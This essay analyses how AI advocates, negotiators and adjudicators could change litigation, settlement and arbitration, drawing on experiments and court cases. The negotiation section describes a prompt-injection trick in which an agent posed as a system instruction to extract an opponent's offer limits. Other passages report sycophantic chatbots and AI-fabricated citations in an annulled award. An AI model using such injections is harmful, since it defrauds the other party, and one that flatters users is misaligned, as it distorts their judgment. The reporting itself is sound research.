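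A judge who investigates 100 disputes alone and finds proof in half of them decides those 50 correctly and has to guess the other 50. Half the guesses are right, so the judge decides 75 disputes correctly. Adversarial procedure would also produce 75 correct decisions if both parties had proof half the time, because the judge could learn nothing from their silence. Its advantage therefore comes from the judge knowing which party ought to have the evidence.

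Block and Parker (2004), in *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding*, tested this on the disputes in their experiment where the decisive fact never came out. The inquisitorial referees were more accurate, the opposite of what Shin's model predicts. An earlier version, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000), reports that the referees did not reason about missing evidence the way Shin assumed. The adversarial referees were also more inclined to split the money equally, as Dewatripont and Tirole's theory of advocates predicts.

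If real judges also fail to learn from silence, the tenant's AI advocate becomes more useful. A judge who guesses whenever there is no proof will be right in only 75 of the 100 disputes. If an AI advocate raises the tenant's chance of having proof from 10% to 90%, the parties will prove the carpet's age in 90 disputes, and the judge will be right in 95 while still guessing in the other 10. The AI advocate could also point out that the landlord should have had an invoice and hasn't produced one.

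### Do questioning judges make up their minds too soon?

A judge who chooses which issue to investigate first needs some theory of the case. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller warned that such a theory "tends, quickly and imperceptibly, to become a fixed conclusion" (quoted by Gross). The judge then notices evidence that confirms the theory and pays less attention to the rest.

In 1972 the psychologist John Thibaut and colleagues tested Fuller's idea. They biased mock judges about the outcome, then had either two opposing people or one neutral person present the facts. The bias influenced the decision less after two opposing presentations. Gross objects that the mock judges were students, whereas the German system depends on professionals trained to question their first impressions, as good doctors do. He thinks an active judge may even be better able than a passive one to test an early guess.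 If Gross is right, the risk depends heavily on how a country selects and trains its judges.

The experiment is also weak evidence about German civil courts because lawyers for both sides still argue there. If a judge settles on a theory too early, the side it hurts will object. In cases without lawyers, AI advocates should make such objections better and more common.

A judge's early view can also enter the case through the record of testimony. German courts don't usually keep a full transcript. Instead, the judge dictates a summary of the testimony, which the clerk reads back so that the witness and the lawyers can suggest corrections. Bohlander reports that Langbein's critics cited a study of this practice as a sign that judges may distort what a witness said or steer the witness towards the judge's own view. A cheap automatic transcript would expose any distortion, but it wouldn't stop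 a judge from asking leading questions.

A second experiment weakens the usual reply that partisans make up for their bias by investigating more thoroughly. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, asked 104 law students to investigate a stabbing by buying facts, each more expensive than the last. Half represented a client and earned more if the client won, while the others had to help the judge reach a fair decision.

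The partisans searched harder than the neutral investigators only when the facts were against them. When just a quarter of the facts helped their client, partisans bought 26 facts on average, while neutral investigators bought about 20. When the facts were balanced or favourable, there was no reliable difference. Two partisans together presented no more distinct facts to the judge than two neutral investigators did.

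They did change the balance, though, because the losing side's extra effort made its case look stronger:

| Investigators | Balance of the facts they found | Balance of the facts they presented |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral investigators | 25–75 | 25–75 |
| Two opposing partisans | 25–75 | 36–64 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 25–75 | 33–67 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 75–25 | 88–12 |

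(The first number in each pair is the share that helped the weaker side in the first two rows, and the partisan's client in the others.)

Lind and colleagues see a benefit in this bias towards the underdog, because the first facts found may be unrepresentative and a harder search can correct the impression they give. If the first facts were representative, however, the bias makes a strong case look weaker than it is. AI advocates might reduce this distortion. In the experiment, the winning side could save money by stopping early, but when another search costs almost nothing, neither side has much reason to stop before reading everything.

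The mixed pairs resemble a dispute in which only one side has an AI advocate and a neutral official handles the rest. The partisan's client gained in every version, even when the facts already favoured that client. A neutral investigator may therefore be a poor substitute for an opposing advocate, unless both parties have to rely on neutral investigators.

### Who pays for the judge's time?

Kötz argues that judge-led questioning suits ordinary disputes over small sums because a modest amount of work by judges replaces a lot of work by lawyers. Suppose each side's lawyer spends ten hours on a case and the judge spends two. If the judge takes over the questioning, each lawyer might spend six hours and the judge four. Total work falls from 22 hours to 16, but the courts need twice as many judges to decide the same number of cases. Taxpayers pay most of the cost of those extra judges, while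 most of the savings go to the parties.

AI advocates make this trade less attractive. If the lawyers' 20 hours become a few dollars of computing, an extra hour from the judge saves the parties almost nothing, though it can still save the judge some reading. If AI advocates expand the seller's dispute to 1,000 pages on each of the three issues, deciding the time limit issue first saves the judge 800 pages on average, or 20 hours at 40 pages an hour. The German judge's power to choose the order of the issues may therefore become more useful than the power to question witnesses.

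Guerra and colleagues find that inquisitorial procedure is cheaper, but Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. They still think inquisitorial procedure may be better, because it lets the state control all spending on investigation. Under adversarial procedure, a defendant's investigation depends on personal wealth, which can produce large inequalities. This argument for inquisitorial procedure weakens if everyone can afford a good AI advocate.

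### Would people accept it?

People may also object to a judge who takes over their case. *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts* describes an experiment in which 111 male undergraduates, facing an accusation they knew was false, considered an adversarial procedure fairer than one led by the judge. Perceived fairness could matter even if both procedures were equally accurate, because a losing party who thinks the process was fair may be more willing to accept the decision.

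But Gross points out that Thibaut and Walker's related studies presented people with a very bleak version of inquisitorial procedure. The parties had no representative and no part in producing the evidence, whereas German parties have both. The studies also measured students' preferences between procedures that most of them had never used. Gross would rather know how Americans and Germans feel about their own courts after a real case, but in 1987 he could find no useful evidence on this.

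If people mainly want a chance to put their own case, an AI advocate could make it easier for them to accept a judge who leads the questioning. A tenant who freezes in front of the judge could hand over a clear account and a list of questions for the landlord, both written beforehand with the AI's help. The judge would still decide which questions to ask.

### Courts without lawyers

The judge's questions should matter most where neither side has a lawyer, but there is little direct evidence. The closest evidence comes from the Massachusetts housing court and unemployment appeals, where offers of full representation had no detectable effect on who won. Active judges there may have done some of a lawyer's work, but they may also have left lawyers little room to help.

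Germany's lowest civil courts are designed for people without lawyers. When Bohlander wrote, anyone could bring a claim of up to 10,000 marks there without a lawyer, and the judge's duty to point out gaps in a case applied to them too. That duty is especially useful to someone who doesn't know which facts matter. An AI advocate can ask about missing facts earlier and without seeming to take sides, which a judge can't easily do. But it might also make its user look more competent than they are. A judge who receives a claim that reads like a lawyer's work may assume that the user understands it, and give fewer warnings.

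Even in Germany, a judge doesn't examine every claim. A creditor can apply for a payment order, which a court clerk issues without considering whether the debt is real. If the debtor doesn't object, the creditor can then get an enforceable order without anyone examining the merits. An objection sends the case to a judge, who requires the creditor to set out the facts and name the evidence. As with American debt claims, an AI advocate may help most by sending the objection on time.

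## What happens when AI agents negotiate for both sides?

Most legal disputes settle, so AI advocates may affect more people through negotiation than in court. They may also change how many disputes judges have to decide. If 95 out of 100 disputes settle and AI advocates reduce that to 90, courts will have twice as many to decide, even if nobody files an extra claim.

### When is there room to settle?

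A settlement is possible when the parties' disagreement about the expected award is smaller than their combined trial costs. Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000 and thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, while the defendant thinks the plaintiff's chance is 50%. The plaintiff expects to win $70,000 on average and the defendant expects to pay $50,000, so they disagree by $20,000. If a trial would cost each of them $15,000, settling saves them $30,000 in total, which is more than the disagreement, so they can settle. If a trial would cost each of them $5,000, settling saves $10,000, and no payment would leave both better off than a trial.

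In symbols, there is room to settle when

(p₁ − p₂) × J ≤ c₁ + c₂,

where J is the award, p₁ and p₂ are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance, and c₁ and c₂ are their trial costs. The last row of the table shows what happens if AI forecasts narrow the disagreement to 0.05.

| Estimates of the plaintiff's chance | Trial cost for each side | Least the plaintiff will accept | Most the defendant will pay | Room to settle |
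|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | $15,000 | $55,000 | $65,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | $5,000 | $65,000 | $55,000 | none |
| 0.6 and 0.55 | $5,000 | $55,000 | $60,000 | $5,000 |

Cheaper trials therefore make settlement harder unless forecasts improve. If a trial costs each party $15,000, they can settle with estimates up to 30 percentage points apart. At $5,000 each, their estimates must be within 10 points, and at $500, within one point. Guerra and colleagues' cheaper, judge-led procedure may have had the same drawback. If the contest model is right about large lawsuits, the problem is smaller in those cases because the parties spend their savings on more argument, so trials stay expensive.

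In larger English cases, the loser normally pays much of the winner's legal costs. Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, points out that a loser-pays rule makes settlement less likely, because two optimistic parties then disagree about the costs as well as the award. In the first row of the table, they would disagree by 20% of $130,000 instead of 20% of $100,000, and the room to settle would shrink from $10,000 to $4,000.

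### What can a forecast settle?

Gans mainly asks what happens when somebody sells a forecast of the verdict. In the model, the forecast is always right, and the buyer can prove what the forecast was. A plaintiff who learns that they will win shows the forecast to the defendant. A plaintiff who learns that they will lose keeps quiet, but the defendant knows about the purchase and can guess the reason. One purchase therefore informs both sides, so they settle for roughly the full award if the plaintiff would win, and the plaintiff drops the case otherwise.

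If the parties already agree about the odds, they settle first and save the price of the forecast. If they disagree, one of them may buy it. In the second row of the table, where there is no room to settle, each side would pay up to $5,000 for a forecast, because that is the trial cost it would avoid. (With equal costs each would rather let the other buy, a problem that Gans leaves for later work.)

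In the first row, the parties would have settled for $60,000 without a forecast. But the plaintiff thinks a forecast would raise the average payment to $70,000, and the defendant thinks it would lower it to $50,000, so each would pay up to $10,000 for one. They can't both be right, and buying the forecast wouldn't spare them a trial, since they would have settled anyway.

A chatbot's forecast is much easier to manipulate than the one in this model. A party can ask ten times, describe the facts a little more favourably each time, and show the opponent only the best answer. The opponent then has no reason to believe a favourable forecast, and can infer little if the party doesn't share one. The parties could avoid this by requesting one forecast together, based on the same documents, an option that Gans mentions but doesn't analyse.

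A forecast also needs the facts, and Gans assumes that neither side has private information. In *AI and the Nature of Disagreement* (2024), Niblett and Yoon argue that AI helps most when the parties misjudge how well-defined law applies to their facts. It helps less when they disagree about which rule should govern the dispute, or about what happened, since evidence of what happened is often private. In the deposit case, a model that has read thousands of rulings could tell both parties how much a landlord can usually recover for an eight-year-old carpet, but not whether the stain was there when the tenant moved in.

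The parties may still settle when one of them has private facts, but the settlement can be a bad one. Suppose the landlord has the cleaner's email about the old stain and knows that the tenant's chance of recovering £700 is 80%. The tenant has never seen the email and estimates 40%. With hearing costs of £100 each, the tenant will accept anything above £180 and the landlord will pay up to £660. They will probably settle, perhaps for far less than the £560 the claim is worth.

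Agreement between forecasts doesn't guarantee a good settlement either. If both parties in the $100,000 dispute rely on the same model, and it estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning at 0.6 when the true figure is 0.4, they will settle quickly for about $60,000 instead of $40,000. A high settlement rate would therefore be poor evidence that AI advocates make outcomes more accurate.

### Do AI agents reach a deal?

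Even when both parties would gain from settling, each wants the largest possible share and may hold out too long for it. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) tested how often AI agents do this by running a competition in which people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. In the final round, 197 agents all negotiated with one another over a used chair, a job contract and the terms of a rental. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. The competition, including a first round over a used table, had 180,098 negotiations in total.

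The agents reached a deal in 75% of the talks about the table, 69% of those about the job, 68% of those about the chair and 63% of those about the rental. In the rental talks, each side got 500 points if there was no deal, while the average score was about 1,900. Whether an agent reached a deal depended heavily on its instructions, since the best agent reached one in 87% of its rental talks and the worst in 39%.

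Agents told to be friendly and show empathy closed more deals, which gave them higher overall scores in the job and rental talks even though they got less out of each deal. Agents told to be dominant got more out of each deal but created less value for the two sides together. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose designer told it that only winning mattered. Its opponents often walked away, so it claimed little value.

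The people who entered both rounds nevertheless made their agents colder and more dominant after seeing the first results. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that competitive pressure was the reason. Litigants may well do the same, because a client can see what a tough agent won in its last deal more easily than the deals it failed to close.

A newer experiment, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), found almost no deadlock. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained over supply contracts in which only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. In 9,840 negotiations, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains, before counting losses from delay. They averaged about three rounds, whereas ideal bargainers would have needed 1.25. Each extra round in the experiment reduced the deal's value, and these delays destroyed 21% to 34% of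 the possible gains. AI agents can finish three rounds in minutes, so this loss should be much smaller in a real dispute.

The fall in deadlock from about 30% to 1% may not be due to better models, because the experiments also differed in other ways. Liang and Xu gave every agent the formulas for its own profit and used the same basic instructions throughout. Vaccaro and colleagues used instructions from people competing for prizes, and told each agent to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation. *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* also suggests that instructions matter. It reports that agents without explicit instructions to cooperate succeeded 50% to 80% less often than agents with them, and 50% to 60% less often than people.

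Current models can bargain about as well as people. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), 216 people and several leading models played the same trading games, and the two groups made similar total gains. Statistical agents built for the task gained the most, although the other players often rejected their aggressive offers.

None of these talks took place under the threat of a lawsuit. A buyer who dislikes a seller can go to another shop, but a tenant can only settle with the landlord who has the deposit. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, who worked on the competition, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may put up with coldness. A landlord's agent might therefore get away with being rude to a tenant who can't face a hearing. However, *Simulating Dispute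 Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) found that a competitive style led to fewer settlements and a higher risk of litigation in simulated legal disputes with a mediator. Giving the parties more turns to bargain helped only slightly.

### What does the side with the weaker model lose?

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI buyers and sellers haggle over real products, from electronics to houses. When both sides used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, prices were about 6% below retail. Buyers who used a weaker model against it paid 1% to 2% more than this price, while sellers who did so received 7% to 14% less. Those sellers' profits must have fallen by a larger percentage, because the goods cost them the same.

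In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the gap between the stronger and weaker models was similar for buyers and sellers. For a week, 69 employees let Claude agents trade real belongings for them, with a budget of $100 each and no human approval of individual deals. In the version that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three parallel versions, and in two of them it randomly assigned each person either Opus 4.5, its best model then, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Across all four versions, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the weaker model cost its user roughly 12% or 13% per item.

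The people with Haiku didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. A litigant would probably find it even harder to notice a bad settlement, because there is no listed price to compare it with.

In Project Deal, telling agents to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect on prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. If that holds in legal disputes, a client with a weak model can't compensate by telling it to be tough.

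The strongest model isn't always the best bargainer, however. In Liang and Xu's experiment, switching the buyer from GPT-5.2 to the smaller GPT-5-mini reduced its share of the gains from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Alibaba's best Qwen model, though highly capable in other respects, kept only 27% when selling to other companies' best models. A party that chooses an AI advocate by its general test scores could choose badly.

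In a legal dispute, the option of going to court limits how much a weak negotiator can lose. In the first row of the table, any settlement falls between $55,000 and $65,000, so poor bargaining can cost the plaintiff at most $10,000. Lower hearing costs make settlement harder, but they also protect the side with the worse AI advocate by narrowing the settlement range. In the original deposit example, cutting each side's hearing cost from £100 to £20 would shrink the range from £320–£520 to £400–£440.

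This protection fails if the agent accepts an offer that is worse than going to court. The weakest group of models in Liang and Xu's experiment agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the best. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check on every deal, which is easy when the client's limit is a known cost. A litigant's limit depends on a forecast of the trial, so an inaccurate forecast makes the check unreliable.

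Telling an agent its limit also carries a risk. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price they could afford, and they got average discounts up to nine percentage points smaller than agents with tight budgets did. Some told the seller their budget and then paid more than the retail price. A defendant who authorises an AI advocate to pay up to $65,000 may therefore pay more than one who authorises $60,000, though a limit that is too low can prevent a settlement.

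*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness in a simulated market where AI agents ordered meals and hired contractors. Some agents got their customers nearly the best possible result, but only when a perfect search had already picked out the three best businesses. All the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. A tenant's agent has only one landlord to deal with, so it doesn't need to search, but it would give the landlord most of the settlement range if it took the first acceptable offer.

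A hostile opponent can also try to extract the limit directly. In the negotiation competition, one of the agents most successful at claiming value sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction. The message asked them to list three offers, from their opening offer to their final one, and promised that the sender wouldn't see the answer. This is prompt injection, in which an outsider disguises text as an instruction to the model. A human lawyer would recognise the trick. Newer models may resist it better than GPT-4o-mini did, but if it worked even once, the landlord would learn the lowest offer the tenant will accept.

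### Does an AI advocate calm or inflame its own client?

Gilson and Mnookin explain in *Disputing Through Agents* (1994) how lawyers can help opposing parties cooperate. Both parties would often save money by exchanging documents willingly and making reasonable offers, but each fears that the other will exploit this. They can trust each other more if both hire lawyers with a reputation for cooperating. Such a lawyer won't risk that reputation for one client and may withdraw if the client insists on a fight. The client then has to pay a new lawyer to learn the case, and the opponent sees the change and can prepare for a fight. This works best where the same lawyers meet often enough to know one another's reputations.

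Lawyers don't always play this role. Those who charge by the hour earn more from a longer dispute. The New Jersey lawyers who moderated employers' offers did so only in the early years. A company that sells an AI advocate for a fixed subscription earns nothing extra from a longer lawsuit. It also takes part in far more disputes than any lawyer, so in principle it could build a very strong reputation for reasonable conduct.

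A client controls its AI advocate and can replace it in a minute. If one chatbot refuses to demand 10,000 pointless documents, the client can change the instructions or try another without the opponent knowing. An advocate's reputation for cooperation would therefore help only if the provider stopped clients from changing some of its behaviour and the opponent could check which advocate it was facing.

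Chatbots also tend to take their user's side. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again, so competition for users may not remove the problem.

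These were personal conflicts, so the effect on lawsuits could be larger or smaller. But a little flattery can prevent a settlement. Suppose both parties in the $100,000 dispute would put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 0.6 after an honest assessment. If each AI advocate inflates its own client's chance by six points, the plaintiff will estimate the plaintiff's chance at 0.66 and the defendant will estimate it at 0.54, so they will disagree by $12,000 about what the claim is worth. If a trial costs each side $5,000, there is no payment both would accept. If it costs each side $15,000, each advocate would have to inflate its client's chance by more than 15 points to prevent a settlement. As AI makes trials cheaper, smaller errors in its advice will be enough to send people to court.

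In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way to a user far more often than to a party's submission, so the way a client asks may matter as much as the choice of model. A tenant who pastes in both sides' letters without saying which is theirs may get a more honest forecast than one who begins by complaining about the landlord. Few angry people will think to do this, so the AI advocate would have to do it for them, for example by making its forecast from a neutral summary before it starts to argue.

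### AI as a mediator

A mediator works for neither party, so an AI mediator has no single client to flatter. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy cite research in which AI mediators received high ratings compared with humans for when they intervened and how they worded their messages. These ratings don't show that the parties reach better agreements.

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, measured this more directly by having 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. After some pairs finished negotiating, an AI system interviewed each party separately and in confidence about what they wanted, then proposed a revised deal. The revised deal replaced the original only if both parties accepted it, which they did 87% of the time.

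Both parties could veto the change, so most of them presumably expected to be at least as well off with it. Some may have accepted it only because an AI system recommended it. The experiment also tested whether AI can improve a deal people have already made, which is easier than ending a deadlock. A dispute about one sum of money leaves little to improve, since every pound the tenant gains is a pound the landlord loses. The mediator can help more when the parties value other things differently. For example, the tenant may care most about a good reference and the landlord about paying in instalments, and neither may want to tell the other.

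An AI mediator could also ask each side in confidence for its limit and announce only whether there is room to settle. In the first row of the table, the plaintiff's true limit is $55,000 and the defendant's is $65,000. But each has a reason to exaggerate in the hope of a better price. If each shifts its limit by $6,000 on its AI advocate's advice, the plaintiff will report $61,000 and the defendant $59,000, and the mediator will conclude that they can't settle.

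## Can AI adjudicators keep up with AI advocates?

A dispute that doesn't settle needs an adjudicator, and AI has so far made arguing a case take much less work than judging one. In the earlier example, a judge reads 40 pages an hour, and AI advocates expand each side's filings from 30 pages to 300. Suppose the judge has 1,200 hours a year for cases, and each case also needs a two-hour hearing and an hour and a half to write the decision. The table shows how many cases the judge could decide and how much AI could help the judge.

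| Situation | Hours of reading | Hours of hearing and writing | Cases per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pages from each side | 1.5 | 3.5 | 240 |
| 300 pages from each side | 15 | 3.5 | 65 |
| 300 pages each, but the judge reads a 30-page AI summary and checks 60 original pages | 2.25 | 3.5 | 209 |
| The same, and AI drafts the decision, which saves an hour | 2.25 | 2.5 | 253 |

Without help, the court would need nearly four times as many judges to decide the same number of cases, before counting any growth in filings. The summary makes up most of that shortfall, but only because the judge skips 540 of the 600 pages. If the summary leaves out the page that should decide the case, a random check of 60 pages has a one in ten chance of finding it. Showing the summary to both parties would be a better safeguard, because the party that needs the missing page has a strong reason to object, and its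 AI advocate can compare the summary with the file in minutes.

An AI system can summarise and check filings, draft a decision for a person to approve, or decide the case itself. A system that does the first well may not do the others well.

### Checking the papers and writing the judgment

Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears appeals about public contracts. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, tested AI on the chamber's routine checks and its judgments. The checks covered 16 details of each appeal, such as its date, the fee paid and whether the appellant had notified the public body. GPT-4.1 got about 98% of these details right across 101 past cases.

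That is very good, but small errors add up. If each of the 16 answers has a 2% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, more than a quarter of cases will contain at least one mistake. Late appeals also made up only about 4% of the data, so a program that always answered "on time" would have been right about 96% of the time. Karp and colleagues expect these checks to save a lot of time but still want a person to review the results.

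They also entered three models in the chamber's 2025 qualifying exam, which the official examiners marked. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment from a case file, and the pass mark is 50 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 37, Claude 4 Sonnet 30 and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, 8. All three got no points for their use of legal provisions, although they could search statutes and past rulings while the human candidates had to rely on memory. GPT-4.1 also made up a legal problem that wasn't in the case. Its judgment looked professional and impressed the examiners until they read it closely.

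GPT-4o was then given the marking criteria and a correct analysis, and marked the same papers. It gave them 88, 90 and 85, including 28 out of 30 each for legal provisions. A court that used one model to check another's draft could therefore have approved all three.

The exam had only one case file, and these models date from 2024 and 2025. Current models would probably score higher, but the mistakes that remain in better models will be harder to spot, so a higher score wouldn't necessarily make the reviewer's job easier.

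### The war crimes appeal

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested GPT-4o on a case that the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. In the case, a military chief appealed a tribunal's decision to convict him of helping an army that committed war crimes. Some versions included a precedent that supported the conviction, and others included one that supported reversing it. The versions also differed in whether the defendant regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn assumed that his attitude was legally irrelevant.

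The judges gave the precedent little weight and were more likely to uphold the conviction of the unsympathetic defendant. GPT-4o behaved much more like the students, who followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character. When the precedent supported conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, as did 91% of the students but only 40% of the judges. However, GPT-4o did not follow precedent consistently. When the precedent supported reversal, it still upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of its runs.

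This case is an example of the bottleneck. The trial judgment was about 164,000 words long and the precedent about 37,000. Reading both at 200 words a minute would take almost 17 hours, but the judges had one hour. GPT-4o couldn't take in that much text at once either, so it worked from summaries it had written.

Posner and Saran later repeated the test with other models and settings, and in 12 of the 14 new versions the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Gemini 3 Pro, whose context window could hold the full documents, wasn't very close to either group. The rate at which it upheld convictions differed from the judges' by about 60 percentage points on average and from the students' by 33.

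Posner and Saran reject the conclusion that AI is a better judge because it follows the law more closely. That reasoning would imply that law students are better judges than experienced professionals. Legal formalists think judges should apply the rules as they stand. Legal realists argue that judges sometimes depart from a rule to avoid an unjust or absurd result, and that this helps keep the law acceptable to the public. On the realist view, GPT-4o's consistency could be a weakness. Without an agreed standard for a good decision, the experiment can't show who judged better.

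The argument about students isn't conclusive. Experience may mainly help judges to assess witnesses or manage a trial, and a one-hour written exercise about an unfamiliar tribunal tests neither. AI and judges are also easier to compare where the law has a single measurable aim than in a dispute over fair wear and tear, where a court can't later measure whether it was right. Posner and Saran cite a study of bail in New York, where judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. It found that a statistical model could have reduced jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime.

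### A car accident and newer models

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) used a more ordinary case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A passenger had suffered $750,000 of pain and other non-financial harm in a car accident. Kansas law limited compensation for such harm to $250,000, while Nebraska law had no limit. The judge had to decide which state's law applied.

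| Decision-maker | Share of decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Human judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

Many of the judges seem to have disliked the limit. They chose Nebraska law 69% of the time, though it was correct in only 54% of their cases. Posner and Saran doubt that all these departures were mistakes. Half of the versions used a flexible standard, under which the judge had to decide which state was most closely connected to the dispute, and this leaves room for disagreement. The other half used a strict rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. Averaged across versions, the judges followed the strict rule about 77% of the time and the flexible standard about 45%. Discretion may therefore explain much of the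 gap between the judges and GPT-5, but the judges still departed from the strict rule in almost a quarter of cases.

GPT-5's perfect score came from 200 runs on eight versions of one dispute, so it shows that the model was reliable on that question, not that it would decide 200 different cases correctly. GPT-4.1's errors were systematic. It always applied the flexible standard correctly but never the strict rule, apparently because it defaulted to the law of the state where both people lived. A human judge who made this error would affect one courtroom, but a widely used model could repeat it in thousands of cases before anyone noticed.

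### The same question, 20 times

Parties also need to know whether an AI adjudicator would give the same answer if asked again. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. Each model then received every question 20 times, in identical words and with the randomness setting at zero.

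Claude 3.5 gave at least one conflicting answer on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. o1, whose randomness couldn't be turned off, did so on 14 of the 50 questions it was given. A legal expert who compared some of the conflicting answers found none of the reasoning unsound, and the answers differed only in how they weighed the arguments.

This measure counts a question as unstable if even one of 20 answers differs, and many of GPT-4o's and Gemini's unstable questions had only a few differing answers. These were also cases on which human judges had disagreed, so a different panel might have decided some the other way. All the models date from 2024. The newest ones are probably steadier, but in Suttle and Lillis's 2026 experiment, reversing the order of the parties still changed between 11% and 18% of the three leading models' decisions.

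A court could ask the model 21 times and take the majority. If the model favours the tenant in 70% of its answers, the majority will favour the tenant about 97% of the time. This makes the decision more predictable, but a model that leans towards the wrong party will then be wrong almost every time. Taking the majority would also hide from the parties how close the case was, which might matter to a tenant considering an appeal.

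### Who uses AI to decide disputes?

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened an AI arbitrator to construction disputes in November 2025 (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). It only takes cases with two parties and no witnesses. According to Mayer Brown (2025), this excludes disputes that depend on a witness's credibility. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke says the AAA trained the system on its own past construction awards.

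The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes a service that both parties must agree to use. They submit their documents and confirm that the AI has summarised them accurately. The AI then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award that cites the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the award.

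The AAA says on its *AI Arbitrator* page that the service cuts costs by 35% to 45% and time by 20% to 25%, and advertises "100% Human Judgment". But *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) quotes the AAA's chief technology officer as saying that the idea is "to let the AI lead" while a human reviews and validates the output. Both descriptions could fit the same procedure. The real test of the human's role is how often the arbitrator rejects the AI's proposed winner, and the AAA could publish that figure.

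Judges in public courts use AI less formally. Suttle cites Northwestern University research suggesting that 60% of US judges use AI tools in their judicial work. That figure doesn't separate judges who use AI only to find cases from those who let it draft their reasons. In Germany, IBM is working with regional courts on systems for tasks from case management to drafting judgments. The British government plans AI assistants for research and case analysis in the Crown Courts, which try serious crimes. Ireland's guidelines for judges warn against relying on AI for legal analysis.

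### The award that a Quebec court annulled

In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitral award because the arbitrator had delegated too much to AI. A care provider in Montreal had claimed about $1.2 million for a period when it had beds available but received no payment. In August 2025, after a half-day hearing, the arbitrator dismissed the claim because the provider had given notice too late. His award relied on legal sources that didn't exist. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) reports that AI had invented every legal citation in the award, and calls the judgment the first publicly reported annulment of this kind.

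The arbitrator may still have reached the right result. The Quebec Superior Court had no power to correct his reading of the law, and it noted that a higher court had already upheld a similar notice deadline. It objected to how he reached the decision. The parties had chosen him from a list of ten and were entitled to a decision that was his own. The judge, Martin Sheehan, also argued that writing reasons is part of deciding, because people often don't discover that their first impression was wrong until they try to justify it.

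The judgment still allows decision-makers to use clerks, research assistants and advice from colleagues, provided that they remain responsible for the reasons. Taylor Wessing (2026) adds that an award can survive if AI played only a minor part in it. But in this case, according to Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026), the court gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, nearly five years after the dispute began.

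The judgment lists rigidity among the risks of AI, on the grounds that programs follow a fixed logic to a predetermined result. That describes older software better than language models, in which Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found nearly the opposite problem.

### Responsibility and honest reasons

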